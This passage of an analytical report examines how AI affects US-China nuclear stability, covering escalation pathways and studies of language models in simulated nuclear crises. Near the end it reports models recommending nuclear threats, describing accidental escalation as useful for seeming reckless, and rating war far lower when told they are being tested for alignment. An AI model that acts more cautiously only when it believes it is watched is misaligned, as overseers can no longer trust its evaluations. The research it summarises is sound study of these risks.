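Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, writes that Chinese specialists worry that AI-enabled surveillance could find China's land- and sea-based nuclear forces and expose them to long-range precision strikes. They also expect AI to improve American missile defence through better early warning. Yuan cites a 2025 article by Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao on American military AI and strategic stability. Such articles are better evidence of what Chinese experts discuss than of why leaders ordered more missiles.

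The timing is also evidence that US military AI was not the original cause of China's nuclear buildup. Zhang, who draws on Chinese-language sources, concludes that Beijing set the scale of the new force during Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015–16. Project Maven (2017) and Golden Dome (2025) came later, so neither can explain that decision, though either could lead Beijing to build more.

Older American capabilities are a better explanation. Zhang thinks the main motive was fear that American counterforce weapons and missile defences could leave China unable to retaliate. During the Cold War, China had built its force mainly against the Soviet Union, and few of its missiles could reach the United States. After 2011, China came to see the United States as its main adversary and judged that force inadequate.

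But the Carnegie Endowment (2021) notes that Chinese experts had worried about missile defence and precision strikes for decades without a massive nuclear build-up. It attributes the later build-up partly to China's leaders, who had once had other priorities and now faced growing disputes with Western countries. Goldstein (2022), in *Raising the Minimum*, lists the collapse in relations alongside missile defence and American nuclear doctrine. Kristensen and colleagues add improvements in Russian and Indian arsenals, and China's wish for prestige as a world-class military power. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) asks whether China still seeks only nuclear stability with the United States, given its ambition to build a "powerful strategic deterrent capability system". These sources do not show how much each cause contributed.

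China's choice of weapons also doesn't clearly show whether its main fear is AI-aided tracking. Its most visible investment has been in fixed silos, which the United States can target without tracking them. If Beijing mainly feared tracking, one might expect it to spend first on tunnels, decoys and quieter submarines. Silos make more sense as a way to launch quickly and to force the United States to use up warheads. However, China might also want them as insurance in case its mobile launchers become easier to find.

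### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another state less safe, and the second state's response then threatens the first, even if neither intends an attack. The United States may want better sensors to find invasion ships and conventional missiles, but China cannot be sure that they won't also be used to find its nuclear launchers. Golden Dome's first stage has limited official aims, but Chinese planners have to consider what the whole system could do by 2035.

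American planners face the same uncertainty about China. China's hundreds of new silos could protect its ability to retaliate, or they could support nuclear threats against Taiwan and its partners. Kristensen and colleagues expect the silos to significantly affect American strike plans, because the United States has typically targeted an enemy's nuclear forces. If Washington deployed more warheads to cover the silos, China's calculation would change again. Kimball (2026) notes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are all modernising their arsenals, and that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026.

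Beliefs about AI can drive this competition before the technology works. China needs years to build silos and submarines, so it cannot wait for proof that American tracking works. If the United States exaggerates its AI to impress Beijing, China may therefore build a larger arsenal. Horowitz argues that beliefs about AI also influence the risks states will take with it in their own nuclear forces.

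A larger Chinese force would not necessarily make a crisis more dangerous. Kristensen and colleagues suggest that leaders who worry less about losing their missiles may be less likely to overreact, because they can wait. Warheads that could survive an attack would allow this, but with silos that depend on launch on warning, Chinese leaders might have only a few minutes to decide whether a reported attack was real.

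## Speed, error and unintended escalation in a crisis

If Chinese leaders have only minutes to judge a reported attack, a mistake could start a war that nobody planned. Few analysts expect AI to cause such a war by launching missiles itself. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to delegate the decision to launch, and that the danger comes from arms races, miscalculation and the speed of machines, which make people more likely to choose war. A crisis over Taiwan could escalate unintentionally in four main ways: leaders have too little time, people believe a false report, automated systems react to each other, or a conventional strike hits nuclear forces.

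### Too little time to decide

When AI speeds up one side's conventional attacks, the other side fears losing its forces or leaders before it can decide what to do. The threatened side may shorten its procedures by letting junior commanders fire, for instance, or by preparing to launch on warning, as China seems to be doing. Its leaders then have less time to notice a mistake. Horowitz adds that people under time pressure rely more on quick intuition than on careful reasoning.

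The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows how valuable time can be. Almost all of President Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes on the Soviet positions in Cuba, although they did not know whether nuclear weapons had already arrived, according to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*. Kennedy also leaned towards an attack on the first day, but he had almost a week to think and announced a naval blockade instead.

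A fast American success could also create time pressure. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment told the journalist Joshua Keating that if AI let the United States win a war over Taiwan quickly, China would be under pressure to use nuclear weapons right away (Keating (2026), *How AI could make wars go nuclear*). If Acton is right, more effective denial during a war would increase this pressure.

Fast decisions in battle need not lead to fast decisions about nuclear weapons. Horowitz points out that nuclear war plans already allow for sudden conventional defeat, and that leaders want to keep control over escalation. A Chinese landing on Taiwan would take days or weeks to fail, even if American software planned each strike in a minute. The argument that faster warfare would rush nuclear decisions is more convincing for attacks on missile bases and command posts, which China might fear losing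 within hours.

### A false report that people believe

Software can produce a false assessment, or people can misread a correct one. A busy commander may accept the resulting report and act on it if it does not show how weak the evidence is. The adversary then sees hostile action without knowing the reason for it.

An AI-generated intelligence report nearly led the US military to use force against a Chinese ship in spring 2026, according to a CNN investigation that Biddle (2026) summarises in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model to produce the report, which indicated that the ship, then in the Middle East, was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. The report was "entirely false", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation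 over AI-generated information*. One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war" (Ruberry, 2026, *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*).

That last judgement is one person's opinion, and boarding a ship does not have to lead to war. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American intelligence made this mistake without using a language model. Inspectors searched the ship with Beijing's consent and found no such ingredients, and the dispute stayed diplomatic. But a forcible boarding would have been more dangerous than an agreed search, and China's navy is far stronger today.

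An adversary or a third party can also plant false information. Keating writes that during the brief 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, misinformation flooded social media on both sides and pushed each towards a more aggressive stance. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) expect AI to amplify people's blind spots and overload leaders with information during a crisis.

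People may believe false reports because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, cited by Horowitz, students monitored a simulated flight. Those with an imperfect automated aid caught 59% of the events the aid missed, while those without one caught 97%. In a simulator study of 25 airline pilots, every pilot who received a false engine-fire warning shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed no fire.

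*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task with a national-security theme. People with the least experience of AI were slightly distrustful of it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little, and levelled off among those who knew most. If the same is true of soldiers, a short introductory course could make them more likely to trust the software too much.

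None of these experiments tested serving officers under threat. Experiments on automation bias with military participants are scarce, so there is no reliable figure for how often a commander would accept a false warning. Patriot crews did accept false warnings in war in 2003. Horowitz argues, however, that militaries want their systems to work, so they test them and have good reason to train operators to question them.

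### The false alarm of 1983 and the airliner of 1988

Two Cold War incidents test these arguments, though neither involved machine learning. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He thought a real attack would involve many more missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the satellites' sensors.

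How much an officer should trust such an alarm depends on how likely an attack already seems. Suppose the alarm sounds in 99% of real attacks and on 0.1% of days without one. If the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If a crisis raises that chance to 1%, about 91% of alarms are real. Officers who wrongly think war is close will therefore overestimate the chance that an alarm is real.

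In July 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* was expecting an attack and fighting Iranian gunboats when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was diving, and the crew shot it down about seven minutes after takeoff.

Petrov prevented a possible disaster in 1983 by distrusting a machine. But a rule that people should always be sceptical of software would not have helped the crew of the *Vincennes* in 1988, because they might have prevented a disaster by trusting theirs. In both cases a second source of information contradicted the alarm, and the important difference is that only Petrov took it into account.

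It is unclear whether machine learning would have done better. Horowitz notes that developers would have to train an early-warning model on simulated attacks, because there are no real ones. The simulations might not have included the unusual sunlight of 1983. In 1988, a model that compared the aircraft's climb and route with airline timetables might have identified it as a civilian flight.

A mistake in a war over Taiwan could also provoke more retaliation than the two incidents did. Iran was exhausted after eight years of war with Iraq and accepted a ceasefire within weeks of losing the airliner. If an American warship shot down a Chinese airliner during a blockade, China would have far more ways to retaliate than Iran had.

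### Automated systems that react to each other

If both sides let software respond to threats, one system's defensive move can trigger the other's, and the exchange can escalate before anyone understands it. This is usually compared to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 9% within minutes as trading programs reacted to each other's sales, then recovered in less than an hour. Keating notes that Paul Scharre's *Army of None* uses the crash to show how automated decisions can get out of control, and that some fear a "flash war".

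If each side raises its readiness by 80% of the rise it sees in the other, an initial rise of 1 leads to responses of 0.8, 0.64 and so on, and the total never exceeds 5. If each side instead responds with 120%, the tenth response is more than six times as large as the initial rise. Overreaction causes the spiral in this example, but the speed of the responses determines how long people have to notice and stop it. Ten responses take ten hours at one an hour, but only ten minutes at one a minute.

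In 2010 an automatic five-second pause in trading on a Chicago futures exchange helped stop a fall in US stock prices, but nobody could impose such a pause on the US and Chinese navies in a crisis.

The main weakness of the flash-war argument is that both governments would have to give software permission to fire, and leaders have good reasons not to. No two militaries' AI systems are known to have escalated in this way. The danger is more plausible for drones or electronic jamming, where automation is more useful and each loss matters less. Even if people approve every shot, software can influence how each side interprets the other's moves.

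### Conventional strikes on nuclear forces

Entanglement means that conventional and nuclear forces share sensors, communications, bases or missiles. In a conventional war, the United States might strike a Chinese missile unit or command post to win that war. If the target also serves China's nuclear forces, Beijing may think the United States has begun trying to disarm China, and may use its nuclear weapons before it loses them.

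Unintended nuclear escalation nearly happened in October 1962. American ships dropped depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The captain could not reach Moscow and came close to firing it. China's DF-26 missiles could create the same uncertainty on land because they can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads.

American nuclear and conventional systems are also entangled. Hays (2026) writes in *On the Precipice* that the modernisation of US nuclear command must fit in with CJADC2, the effort to connect conventional forces. Hirsh (2025) reports in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* that experts find it increasingly hard to keep decisions about nuclear and conventional targets apart. According to Yuan, Chinese thinking about a war over Taiwan weighs the benefits and risks of early strikes on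 American space systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Beijing might attack a satellite to blind the forces hunting its transports, and Washington might fear that the target was its nuclear warning system.

Faster targeting makes entanglement more dangerous by giving staff more targets to approve and less time to ask what else each one does. In a scenario Stephen Herzog of the Middlebury Institute described to Keating, the United States tries to hit a Chinese target with a conventionally armed intercontinental missile, but the launch fails. A battle-management system then reassigns the target to a submarine near the Chinese coast, which Herzog says could cut Beijing's time to interpret the attack from minutes to seconds. Seconds seems too short, since even a ballistic missile from a nearby submarine would probably take several minutes to arrive. Still, the example shows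 how software could choose the quickest weapon without accounting for how the launch would look to Beijing.

Software could also reduce the danger by warning planners that a target may have a nuclear role, if someone has entered that information in the database.

The best evidence against this argument is that Ukraine attacked Russian early-warning radars in 2024 and nuclear-capable bombers in 2025, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and could not have disarmed Russia. China would find similar US strikes on its own forces more threatening, because the United States has the weapons to follow them with a nuclear first strike.

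### A missile dispersal near Taiwan

Suppose China has blockaded Taiwan for ten days. The PLA fears an American strike on its missile bases, so it sends its launchers into the hills. US software learned from earlier exercises, in which launchers usually left their bases before firing, and it labels the movement as preparation to fire. To protect its own forces, the United States moves bombers, tankers and ships away from Guam and Japan. Chinese software reads these departures as the last step before an American attack, and the PLA moves more launchers. People could stop this at several points:

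| Event | Who could stop it | What they would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| US software labels the dispersal as preparation to fire | The analyst who reviews the assessment | How often launchers have dispersed without firing, and whether there are other signs of a launch |
| US forces disperse | The US commander in the Pacific, or the president | How the move will look to Beijing, and which parts of it could wait |
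| Chinese software treats the US move as confirmation | A PLA analyst or commander | That the Americans moved only after the Chinese launchers did |
| China moves more launchers, and the US software raises its estimate | Leaders on both sides | Whether the new evidence is only a reaction to their own moves |
| One side considers firing first | The US president or Xi Jinping | How much of its force would survive if it waited |

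The crucial mistake is to count the other side's reactions as new evidence of its intentions. Suppose American analysts start with a 10% chance that China is about to fire, and believe China is three times as likely to disperse its launchers if it is about to fire as if it isn't. After the first dispersal, the estimate should rise to 25%. American forces then disperse in response, and China moves launchers twice more. If the software treats each of these movements as equally strong evidence, its estimate climbs to 50% and then 75%. But if China would have reacted to the American dispersal this way whether or not it planned to fire, the estimate should still be 25%.

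To notice this, an analyst needs a timeline of both sides' moves, including secret American ones that the intelligence staff may not know about. A PLA officer would need the same information, and the confidence to contradict a system that superiors trust. That confidence could be hard to find in a force that complains about officers who cannot assess a situation themselves.

In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications*, Qi (2026), who teaches at Peking University, proposes a crisis channel between the two governments. Its narrow task would be to establish whether a dangerous AI anomaly is real, faked, contained or spreading. Each side would quickly report when the anomaly happened, what it affected, any signs of spoofing and the steps taken to contain it. The two sides would leave questions of blame for later.

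In the Taiwan example, though, each system is doing what it learned from its training data, so neither has malfunctioned. Washington would have to explain that its dispersal is defensive, but it would say the same if it were preparing an attack. Visible restraint would be more convincing. If the bombers needed tankers to reach China, for example, keeping the tankers on the ground would show that no attack was imminent.

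Dispersal can also make a crisis safer once it is complete. Launchers in the hills and bombers at several airfields are harder to destroy, so both sides have less reason to fire first. The most dangerous period may be the hours while dispersal is under way, when each side sees the other moving and much of its own force is still exposed.

### Trust in machines and fear of a first strike

Horowitz argues that the danger changes as people get used to a technology. At first they overestimate it, which encourages automation bias. After disappointments or accidents they may trust it too little, even as it improves. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better repeating ones. With enough experience, people's expectations come to match what the technology can do, which Horowitz calls calibration.

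Nuclear stability is in most danger when governments are overconfident in AI, because they may rely on a flawed warning system or take risks based on surveillance that works less well than they think. Too little trust is also risky, since an officer might ignore software that correctly identifies a false alarm. But Horowitz suggests that slightly too much distrust could help guard against automation bias in missile warning.

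The theory fits a technology that stays the same long enough for people to learn its limits. The Pentagon wants new AI models within 30 days of their release, so its staff may have to relearn those limits with each model. Horowitz acknowledges that not every technology goes through these stages, and that there is too little evidence to say how AI will affect nuclear stability.

The argument also depends on second-strike capability. A state that is sure it could retaliate after a nuclear attack has little reason to accept the risks of automation, but one that fears losing its leaders and weapons may want a system that can respond faster or without its leaders. Horowitz expects North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to be more tempted than the United States, and sees Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons as consistent with this. Authoritarian governments may also prefer machines because they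 distrust their own soldiers, although they dislike giving up control.

By this logic, China's nuclear build-up could make it less likely to automate dangerously, while American progress in tracking Chinese missiles could have the opposite effect.

Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* describes a game that Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution devised in 2018. Players face a fast-moving nuclear conflict and learn that an enemy cyberweapon may cut the president off from the nuclear forces. Some gave launch authority to officers at the missile sites, and others wanted to automate retaliation completely. In games with 580 players, Schneider's team found that fear of cyberattack did not immediately make players want to use nuclear weapons first. A greater danger was that players who had a cyberweapon became overconfident and attacked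 the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively.

### How AI could reduce the risk

AI could give leaders more time to decide how to respond to a missile launch by recognising it sooner. If a missile takes ten minutes to arrive and the warning takes four, leaders have six minutes to decide. If software cut the warning time to two minutes, they would have eight, a third more. For a 30-minute flight, the same cut adds less than a tenth, so faster warning helps most when time is shortest. It helps only if the false-alarm rate does not rise, because more false alarms would force leaders to make these decisions more often.

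Software could also prevent some human mistakes, because it does not get tired or frightened and can keep checking an aircraft's altitude while a crew is busy fighting. Before a crisis, governments could use AI to simulate many possible wars and learn which moves tend to lead to escalation. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* considers this potentially more stabilising than using AI to make decisions. But the results would depend on the assumptions in the simulations, and China may not behave as an American model predicts.

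If better surveillance showed that China's dispersed launchers were not preparing to fire, the United States would have less reason to fear an attack. But the same surveillance would add to China's fear of losing its ability to retaliate.

### What Chinese scholars expect

Chinese specialists describe many of the same dangers as their Western counterparts. In Yuan's survey of their work, they warn that AI could shorten decision times, that biased or insufficient data could produce false assessments, and that an enemy might contaminate the training data. They also worry that neither side can tell how the other's AI reaches its conclusions, which makes the other side's next move harder to predict in a crisis.

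Qi expects the risk of escalation to grow as AI moves from individual weapons to the command of a whole theatre. A fast, automated battlefield could move too fast for human commanders to follow, or "seduce" them into escalating a local incident. Qi also doubts that requiring a human to authorise a nuclear launch is enough, because AI will influence many earlier decisions.

Yet the experts Yuan surveys are generally confident that nuclear stability will hold. They see no clear sign that nuclear-armed states intend to apply AI to the weapons themselves, and they expect governments to keep protecting their ability to retaliate by hiding, hardening and duplicating their forces. The experts' trust in AI for nuclear command remains fairly low, and they stress human intervention. This suggests that at least some people in China's strategic community would resist automating a launch, though Yuan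 found little public information on how far China has brought AI into its nuclear forces. Specific Chinese views on entanglement are also scarce.

### Jacquelyn Schneider's games about Taiwan

Schneider's group at Hoover has also used a game to test how people use military AI in a US-China crisis. People from government, the military, industry and academia played it between August 2023 and November 2024 (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*). They had to decide how to use a new AI tool as tensions over Taiwan rose.

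Keating played a version in autumn 2025, with American congressional staff and China specialists in the role of China's top military leaders. In the game, a Chinese naval commander asked to switch on an AI system that could coordinate the defences of every ship in the region and fire at threats. The system had reached 95% accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat. If it classified 20 contacts at that accuracy and its errors were independent, there would be a 64% chance of at least one mistake.

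Keating's group switched the system on but required a human order before it fired. It malfunctioned anyway and killed American military personnel, which brought the two countries to the brink of war. All the groups kept the requirement for human approval, however dangerous the crisis became. This is evidence that national-security professionals do not readily hand over control, but the participants were Americans imagining how Chinese leaders would behave, and they faced no real danger.

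*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) used a two-move version of the game with 214 national-security experts, in which the players' first decisions did not change the events that followed. If Keating's session worked the same way, the ship would have fired whatever the players chose. The malfunction therefore does not show that human approval fails, and the game is better evidence of how people respond to an accident than of how to prevent one. To prevent one, the players would have needed to know whether the system could fire without their order, which they could not learn from a test score of 95%.

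## How language models behave in simulated crises

Schneider's games tested how people use a military AI system. Other researchers put a language model in the leader's place and record what it recommends. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The tests therefore matter mainly for what they show about the advice those people might receive, because a model that drafts an assessment or a list of options can influence the decision they make.

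Suppose leaders adopt one in three of the nuclear threats their staff propose. If staff working without a language model propose a threat in 6% of crises, leaders make one in 2% of crises. If a model's drafts raise the staff's share to 18%, leaders make a threat in 6% of crises, even though they still adopt only one in three.

### The first war games

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes an influential early war game that Rivera and colleagues ran in 2024. A single model played eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each nation chose its daily actions from a list of 27, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack, and a language model then described the new state of the world. Rivera's team tried five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, and scored each action from −2 for a step towards peace to 60 for a nuclear attack.

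All five models escalated early, none later de-escalated the conflict, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted when a model would escalate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare. On the scale used to score the models, it takes 30 peaceful steps to cancel out one nuclear attack, so a few extreme actions can dominate a model's average. GPT-4-Base escalated most and was the only model not trained on human ratings. This suggests that such training encourages restraint, though a single model is weak evidence.

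Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with the 214 experts who played their game about Taiwan. In the scenario, the United States announces new missiles for the island, the PLA holds large exercises around it, and an American carrier group sails towards the strait. The researchers asked the models to simulate a team of human players. The models' answers could be more aggressive than the experts', and they varied considerably when the scenario changed. The game had no nuclear options and the models are now old, but few other tests have compared models with professionals.

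*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava et al., 2024) used a similar crisis over Taiwan but had the models answer in free text. Rewording the prompt, or running the same prompt again, changed their decisions, so the inconsistency is not limited to cases where a model chooses from a list of options.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

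In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games over 329 turns as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, signalled what it would do, and separately chose what it actually did. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once and saw each other's signals and actions only afterwards.

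Nuclear-level actions had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe. Only the side that took the action knew this was an accident. In some games, the model's written reasoning then described the accident as useful, because the opponent might now think the model was reckless.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times: Gemini chose it once, and accidents escalated GPT-5.2's less extreme choices to that level twice. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time, so threats led to escalation more often than compliance.

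The rules of the game explain much of this behaviour, which would seriously weaken nuclear deterrence if real governments acted the same way. On each turn, the side that chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough lead won the game. Making a concession therefore always lost at least as much territory as standing still. The prompts also described one leader as unpredictable and very tolerant of risk, and some scenarios warned that an opportunity might not come again.

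Payne's most striking contrast is between games with and without a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other two models but won six of the eight that had a deadline. If deadlines made no difference, six wins in 12 games would be split this unevenly about 6% of the time, so the win record alone is weak evidence that deadlines matter. Its choices changed more clearly, with median peak escalation rising from nuclear posturing in open-ended games to beyond a threat of all-out nuclear attack in games with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, which may account for part of the change.

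The outcome also depended on which models played each other. A game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played a different scenario for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and Reynolds work at CSIS and built their benchmark with Scale AI, one of the companies developing Golden Dome's command system. Two international relations experts wrote the benchmark's 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models answered every version of each scenario five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

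In the escalation scenarios, each model advised one of the nine nuclear-armed states. It could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear weapons. In one scenario, Chinese conventional strikes have destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal, and Gemini recommended threatening to use nuclear weapons if the strikes continued. The table shows how often each model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use:

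| Model | Developer's country | All nine states | Advising the United States | Advising China | Prompts on which all five answers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | China | 22.9% | 12.6% | 19.6% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | 20.3% | 12.5% | 18.8% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | China | 15.5% | 12.1% | 13.5% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 15.1% | 9.8% | 11.8% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States | 13.2% | 9.9% | 8.7% | 72% |
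| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | United States | 9.9% | 8.2% | 9.2% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 9.7% | 5.5% | 10.7% | 36% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | China | 8.3% | 5.9% | 6.4% | 49% |
| All eight | | 14.4% | 9.6% | 12.3% | 43% |

Nearly all of these answers were threats. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, and Claude never did.

Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options more often for China than for the United States, though the gap was usually small. The average rate for North Korea was 31%. Jensen and colleagues warn against calling such differences bias, because states have different nuclear policies and some do threaten early use. That explanation fits China poorly, because China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, which should make nuclear threats less likely. A quarter of the answers for China mentioned this promise in a small sample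 that the researchers read by hand.

The four Chinese models averaged about 17% and the four American ones about 12%. Jensen and colleagues decline to pool models by country, because the models also differ in size, age and safety training. The gap is also weak evidence of a national difference, because randomly dividing these eight models into two groups of four would produce a gap at least as large 23% of the time. The rates vary far more among the Chinese models, from 8% to 23%, than between the two countries' averages. A military would have to test a model to learn how it would advise, because the model's country of origin reveals little.

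All five answers agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts, but even a fairly consistent model could produce that result. If a model gave its most common answer 85% of the time, it would give that answer five times in a row in about 44% of cases. The more serious problem is that on 24% of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, a staff officer who asks only once has an 80% chance of not seeing that recommendation, and a colleague who asks the same question may get the opposite advice.

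Jensen and colleagues also tested the effect of the fixed list of options by adding "None of the above" to a sample of prompts. Models chose it in 19% of escalation answers, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. In arms control, they chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time. The original options, cooperating or refusing, had left out conditional deals, which are the kind governments usually negotiate.

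### How instructions change the answers

Elbaum and Panter wanted to know whether ordinary users could reduce escalation without retraining a model. They repeated the peacetime version of the 2024 war game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran it ten times for each change they tried:

| Change | Fall in the average escalation score |
|---|---|
| About 50 words of advice on escalation in the prompt | 8% |
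| An instruction to balance goals against the risk of unwanted responses | 28% |
| Temperature (the randomness of the output) cut from 1 to 0.5 | 38% |
| Temperature cut to almost zero | 48% |
| An instruction to consider ways to de-escalate | 57% |

With the de-escalation instruction, nuclear actions fell from an average of 0.08 per nation in each simulation to zero. Across eight nations and ten simulations, that average amounts to about six nuclear attacks. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

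Their results support the narrower conclusion that careless settings can make a model look more dangerous than it needs to be. The study tested only one model, which still escalated somewhat under every setting. A low temperature makes a model's answers more predictable, but a model that gives the same wrong answer every time is no safer. The study also measured only escalation, not whether the nations achieved their other goals. Advice that always favours restraint could weaken deterrence, for example by steering a president away from sending ships to break a blockade. GPT-5.2 showed this problem in the open-ended games of Payne's tournament, where it held back while the other two models took territory and won.

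The language of the prompt can also have a large effect. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) describes a test in which a model advises a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with a country that has no nuclear weapons. The prompt says that the country's leaders expect to win and that a nuclear launch brings immediate victory without retaliation. It does not mention civilians. Touchent gave nine models this prompt in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, 30 times in each condition.

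When its side was winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the sides were level, its launch rate fell from 93% in English to 17% in Japanese. When only a launch could prevent defeat, it fell only slightly, from 97% to 90%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 53% to 13% when its side was winning, but stayed at 100% in the other two situations. GPT-5.2 and four other models launched in most runs in both languages.

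The language the model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the question. With an English prompt, telling Sonnet to reason in Japanese instead of English cut launches from 93% to 37%. When it reasoned in Japanese, it often mentioned moral costs or civilian lives. Touchent suggests that the memory of the atomic bombings shapes Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, and that the models absorbed this from their training data. Nobody outside the companies can inspect that data to check. A Claude model translated the prompts, so differences in wording may explain part of the effect.

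A small change to the prompt can shift these rates sharply. Sonnet launched in 40% of the ordinary English runs when its side was winning. When Touchent told the model to do all its analysis in English, which it was presumably doing already, the rate rose to 93%. Touchent did not test Chinese, and Jensen and colleagues tested only English, so neither study shows how a model reasoning in Chinese would advise the PLA.

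### Models that know about the test

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) covers the newest models in these studies, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Twenty models rated how willing they were to start a war, from 0 to 100, in 32 situations. The average rating was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when the prompt began with "You are tested for alignment with human values". Every model's score fell, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's dropped from 26.8 to almost zero.

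The sentence also changed which fact most affected the score. The chance of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12 of the 20 when it was included. Chupilkin stresses that this does not prove deception, but a model may look much more cautious in a safety test whose purpose is stated than it would be in an ordinary planning task.

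Expected success also had a strong effect on older models. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked GPT-4o mini 64,000 times whether it would order an attack. Two of the five scenarios resembled a war over Taiwan. The model gave an average score of 30 for seizing a self-governing island that its country claimed, and 43 for defending such an island against a neighbouring great power. A high chance of victory and strong public support each raised the score by more than 20 points, while heavy casualties or economic damage lowered it by about 5 to 10.

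The chance of success is *p* in the condition for deterrence. A model that gives it so much weight will carry any error in the forecast into its advice. PLA leaders have complained of false reports, and if Chinese officers overstated their chances, a model with these tendencies would recommend war more readily, even if nobody had asked it to estimate the odds itself.

### Comparing the tests

Across studies with very different designs, models' answers change with wording, framing, language or repetition, whether the models choose from a menu or write freely. Models also differ greatly from one another, and their ranking changes with the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in the benchmark's escalation scenarios, but it refused arms-control cooperation more often than five of the other seven.

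Escalation by models over several rounds is also a recurring finding, but people may do the same. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of MBA students in four exercises, including one about the United States, China and Taiwan. When an exercise had a second round, both the students and the models tended to choose more severe actions in that round, an increase that would have looked like a fault of the models if only they had been tested.

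The same study gives a reason to doubt that models can stand in for people. In the first round, individual models made the same choice as the students 25–54% of the time. In the second, agreement fell to 16–33%. The menus had three to six options, so random picks would have matched 17–33% of the time. The students were not professional strategists, so a model's choice is not wrong just because it differs from theirs.

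The rate of nuclear use does not recur at all. Three of the studies tested GPT-5.2, with very different results:

| Test | The model's task | GPT-5.2's use of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a real state, with no score to win | under 0.01% of answers |
| Payne | Win territory, which goes to the side that escalates further | 64% of games |
| Touchent | Win against an opponent that cannot retaliate | 100% of answers in English |

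A game contains many turns, so Payne's figure is not directly comparable with the others. Even so, the figures vary too widely for any of them to reliably estimate what GPT-5.2 would recommend in a real crisis. The results depend heavily on what the prompt rewards, so the instructions that a headquarters writes for its software are important. An order to "win" could bring out behaviour that the model rarely showed in a neutral test.

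### Testing a model in a headquarters

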